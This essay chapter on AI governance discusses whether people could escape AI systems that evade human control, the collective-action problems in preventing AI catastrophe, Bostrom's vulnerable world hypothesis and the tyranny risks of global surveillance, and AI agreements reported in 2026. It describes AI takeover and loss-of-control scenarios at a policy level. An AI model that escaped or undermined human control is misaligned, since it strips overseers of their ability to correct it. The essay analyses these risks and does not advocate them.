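Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, once argued about whether anyone could get away from AI systems that had escaped human control. Maureen Dowd reported in Vanity Fair in 2017 that Musk said one reason to settle Mars was to have somewhere to go if AI turned on humanity. Hassabis was amused and replied that AI would simply follow people there.

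It is only an anecdote, but Hassabis had a point. A radio signal reaches Mars in about 3 to 22 minutes, and settlers would depend on software for their air and water. To keep out a hostile AI system, they would have to refuse every message and update from Earth, while probably still needing spare parts from there. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, seems to have drawn a similar distinction between dangers. In 2016 he told The New Yorker that his backup plan for a pandemic was to fly to a friend's house in New Zealand. Asked in 2023 about his preparations for disaster, he said none of them would help if advanced AI went wrong.

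This applies to the most severe cases, in which AI systems could overcome any human resistance. In a milder case, AI might disable power grids and payment systems for months before people regained control. A farming region with its own water and electricity would then do better than a city, as it would after most disasters. People could also lose control gradually, by leaving more and more decisions to AI. A community that refused could keep control of its own affairs, but it would still have to trade with countries that hadn't, and perhaps defend itself against them.

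### Who would have to agree

When people cannot escape a harm by moving elsewhere, they have to prevent it, which is harder the more people could cause it. For now, few organisations can build the most capable AI systems. Bengio and colleagues estimate that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. If no other systems could cause a catastrophe, an agreement among a handful of companies and the governments that regulate them might be enough to prevent one.

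Blomquist and colleagues point out that large states may form a "privileged group", meaning actors that benefit so much from a public good that they will provide it whatever others do. A government that fears losing control of AI has reason to restrain its developers for its own citizens' sake. But a rival might use the pause to catch up. Each government may then limit its safety efforts because it expects the other to, though both would prefer that neither did.

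*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit the scale of AI training and restrict dangerous research. Because the two countries don't trust each other, inspectors would track the specialised chips that training requires. The coalition would start with a few members, but the proposal calls for coordination that eventually covers "all relevant companies and governments".

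The number of companies able to train a dangerous AI system could grow quickly. Suppose such a system costs $300 million to train today and the cost falls by two-thirds each year. After four years it would cost about $3.7 million, which thousands of organisations could afford, and after six years about $400,000.

Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, so anyone with suitable computers can run these models without having to train their own. Nobody can recall a published model, and users can remove its safeguards fairly easily. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated in October 2025 that open-weight models were about three months behind the best closed ones on average. Its earlier estimate, which used a different method, was about a year.

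On the shorter estimate, an agreement that required the leading companies to guard a dangerous capability but left out open-weight developers might delay its spread by only about three months. The delay could be longer, because a model that matches a rival on standard tests may be worse at long, difficult tasks, and open-weight developers may progress more slowly if the leaders stop producing ideas to copy. But an agreement among the leaders is most useful if it includes whoever is close behind them.

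Once many people can cause the harm, safety becomes a weakest-link problem, which Blomquist and colleagues compare to disease control. They also warn of "regulatory flight", in which developers move to countries with looser rules. The developers' freedom to leave undermines everyone else's protection. Governments of poorer countries may welcome these developers, especially if they think safety rules written elsewhere would keep their countries poor, as many feared limits on emissions would.

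Some parts of AI safety work differently. A reliable way to check whether a model is safe would be a best-shot good, since one laboratory could discover it and everyone could use it. But Blomquist and colleagues note that safety research often also makes AI more capable, so a government may hesitate to share it with a rival.

An agreement can also have fewer parties if it includes all the suppliers of something needed to do harm, instead of everyone who might do it. Very few companies can make the most advanced AI chips, and firms that make DNA to order can check whether a customer is asking for part of a dangerous virus. But a single supplier that refuses to check can make the others' checks useless, and if attackers learned to do without these suppliers, governments would have to find others to control.

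### Bostrom's vulnerable world

Some future danger may have no such bottleneck. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Nick Bostrom, one of the philosophers who described the unilateralist's curse, compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls drawn so far have been white, for mainly beneficial inventions, or grey, for mixed ones. A black ball would be an invention that by default destroys the civilisation that makes it. Nobody knows whether the urn contains one, and people cannot put a ball back once they have drawn it.

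Bostrom asks what would have happened if nuclear weapons had turned out to be easy to make. Real ones need enriched uranium or plutonium, which few governments can produce. If anyone could have made a bomb in a kitchen from ordinary materials, a ban on uranium would have been useless. Among billions of people, some would have used the bomb out of hatred, madness or greed.

As a hypothetical example, if one person in a million would destroy a city given the chance, there would be about 8,000 such people in the world, and police who stopped 99.9 per cent of them would still miss eight.

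Bostrom argues that today's world could not cope with this because states can't watch closely enough to stop every such crime, the world has no reliable way of solving its hardest collective problems, and some people will always act on destructive motives. He also describes black balls that endanger the world through ordinary selfishness, such as a much worse form of global warming, or that give governments a strong incentive to strike first. If technology keeps advancing and a black ball exists, he thinks devastation is very likely unless policing, global governance, or both become much stronger. In his most extreme illustration, everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, and officials watch for signs that somebody is building a weapon.

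Bostrom's argument is hard to fault if the urn contains a black ball, though he doesn't claim that it does. He also discusses the dangers of surveillance and world government at some length. But nobody could leave a worldwide authority with these powers, so if it became cruel or corrupt, a citizen's residual exposure to its abuses would be 1 wherever she lived.

The economist Bryan Caplan developed this objection in *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008). He argued that totalitarian states have been hard to sustain partly because freer and richer countries existed next to them. East Germans and their leaders could see how people in West Germany lived. A totalitarian world government would face no such comparison and no foreign rival, so it might last a very long time. AI would make matters worse if it could do the work of informers and secret police, because the rulers would depend on the loyalty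 of fewer people.

The choice can be put as a comparison of two inescapable harms. Suppose the authority lowers the chance of a catastrophe from p₀ to p₁ and adds q to the chance of a lasting tyranny. If C is the harm of the catastrophe and T that of the tyranny, the authority is worth having when

(p₀ − p₁)C > qT

If the authority cuts the chance of catastrophe from 10 to 2 per cent, and tyranny would be half as bad as the catastrophe, the authority is worth having only if q, the chance of tyranny, is below 16 per cent. Nobody can estimate these numbers well. Someone who thinks AI catastrophe very unlikely and governments very prone to abuse will reject the authority, which isn't unreasonable.

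An authority with narrower powers would be less dangerous. As long as training the most capable AI requires thousands of chips in large buildings, inspectors can monitor the buildings instead of people. Several countries could share control of the inspections so that none could use them against the others. Letting members withdraw would also protect them against abuse, but it would let a government leave when it wanted to build something dangerous, as North Korea did with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

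The prospect of falling costs is a reason to agree early. If dangerous AI could one day run on a few home computers, preventing it would take the kind of surveillance Bostrom describes. Limits on large data centres might delay that day and give researchers time to improve defences. Bengio and colleagues warn, however, that governments that act before the evidence is good may lock in measures that don't work. Narayanan and Kapoor would object that the delay leaves AI in a few hands.

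### What governments and companies have agreed

No binding worldwide agreement on catastrophic AI risk existed in late 2026. On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord with the White House that provides for internal controls and outside auditors. No court can enforce it. The signatories include several of the companies whose restraint would matter most, but no Chinese developer.

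*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the two governments agreed in September to hold what the White House calls a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, expected them to exchange methods of testing models before release. The two governments also agreed on a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents. Both measures require little sacrifice and serve each country's own interest, so they are easier to keep than a promise to slow down.

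After Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI. No written statement from the meeting contains this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes the Chinese state news agency's report that Xi said the two countries should keep AI under human control. Neither country has said how the other could check its compliance. The United States is also tightening its limits on China's access to advanced chips. That may reduce the number of actors who can build dangerous systems, but it gives China another reason to make its own chips, and an agreement based on tracking chips would then have to cover those too.

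Trump has also said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Other governments want more regulation. Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, reports that 22 countries led by Finland and Norway adopted a declaration in September that AI must stay under human control. Most of these countries have no leading AI developer to restrain, so they have little say over the danger they face.

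AI companies have customers, so countries could use access to their markets to press for safety. In 2024 a group of Chinese and Western scientists meeting in Venice suggested that market access could depend on meeting global safety standards (statement reprinted in Gardels, *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*). Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns for limits on AI, wants every country to exclude companies that can't meet basic safety requirements. In a more detailed proposal, Gordon LaForge and Robert C. Orr suggest that countries such as India, Japan, Brazil and the members of the European Union jointly require testing before release and independent audits (summarised in PYMNTS, *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety*, 2026). A company would then comply if it expected to earn more in those countries than the requirements cost, much as countries joined the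 ozone treaty partly to keep their trade.

Threatening to deny market access would do little against a developer that gives its model away and has no sales to lose. The threat also works best on products, and some of the danger arises before a product exists. A rule requiring tests before release might not have covered the internal test that led to the attack on Hugging Face. The middle powers could demand that auditors see a company's internal work as well, but companies would resist this much harder, and the American government might too.
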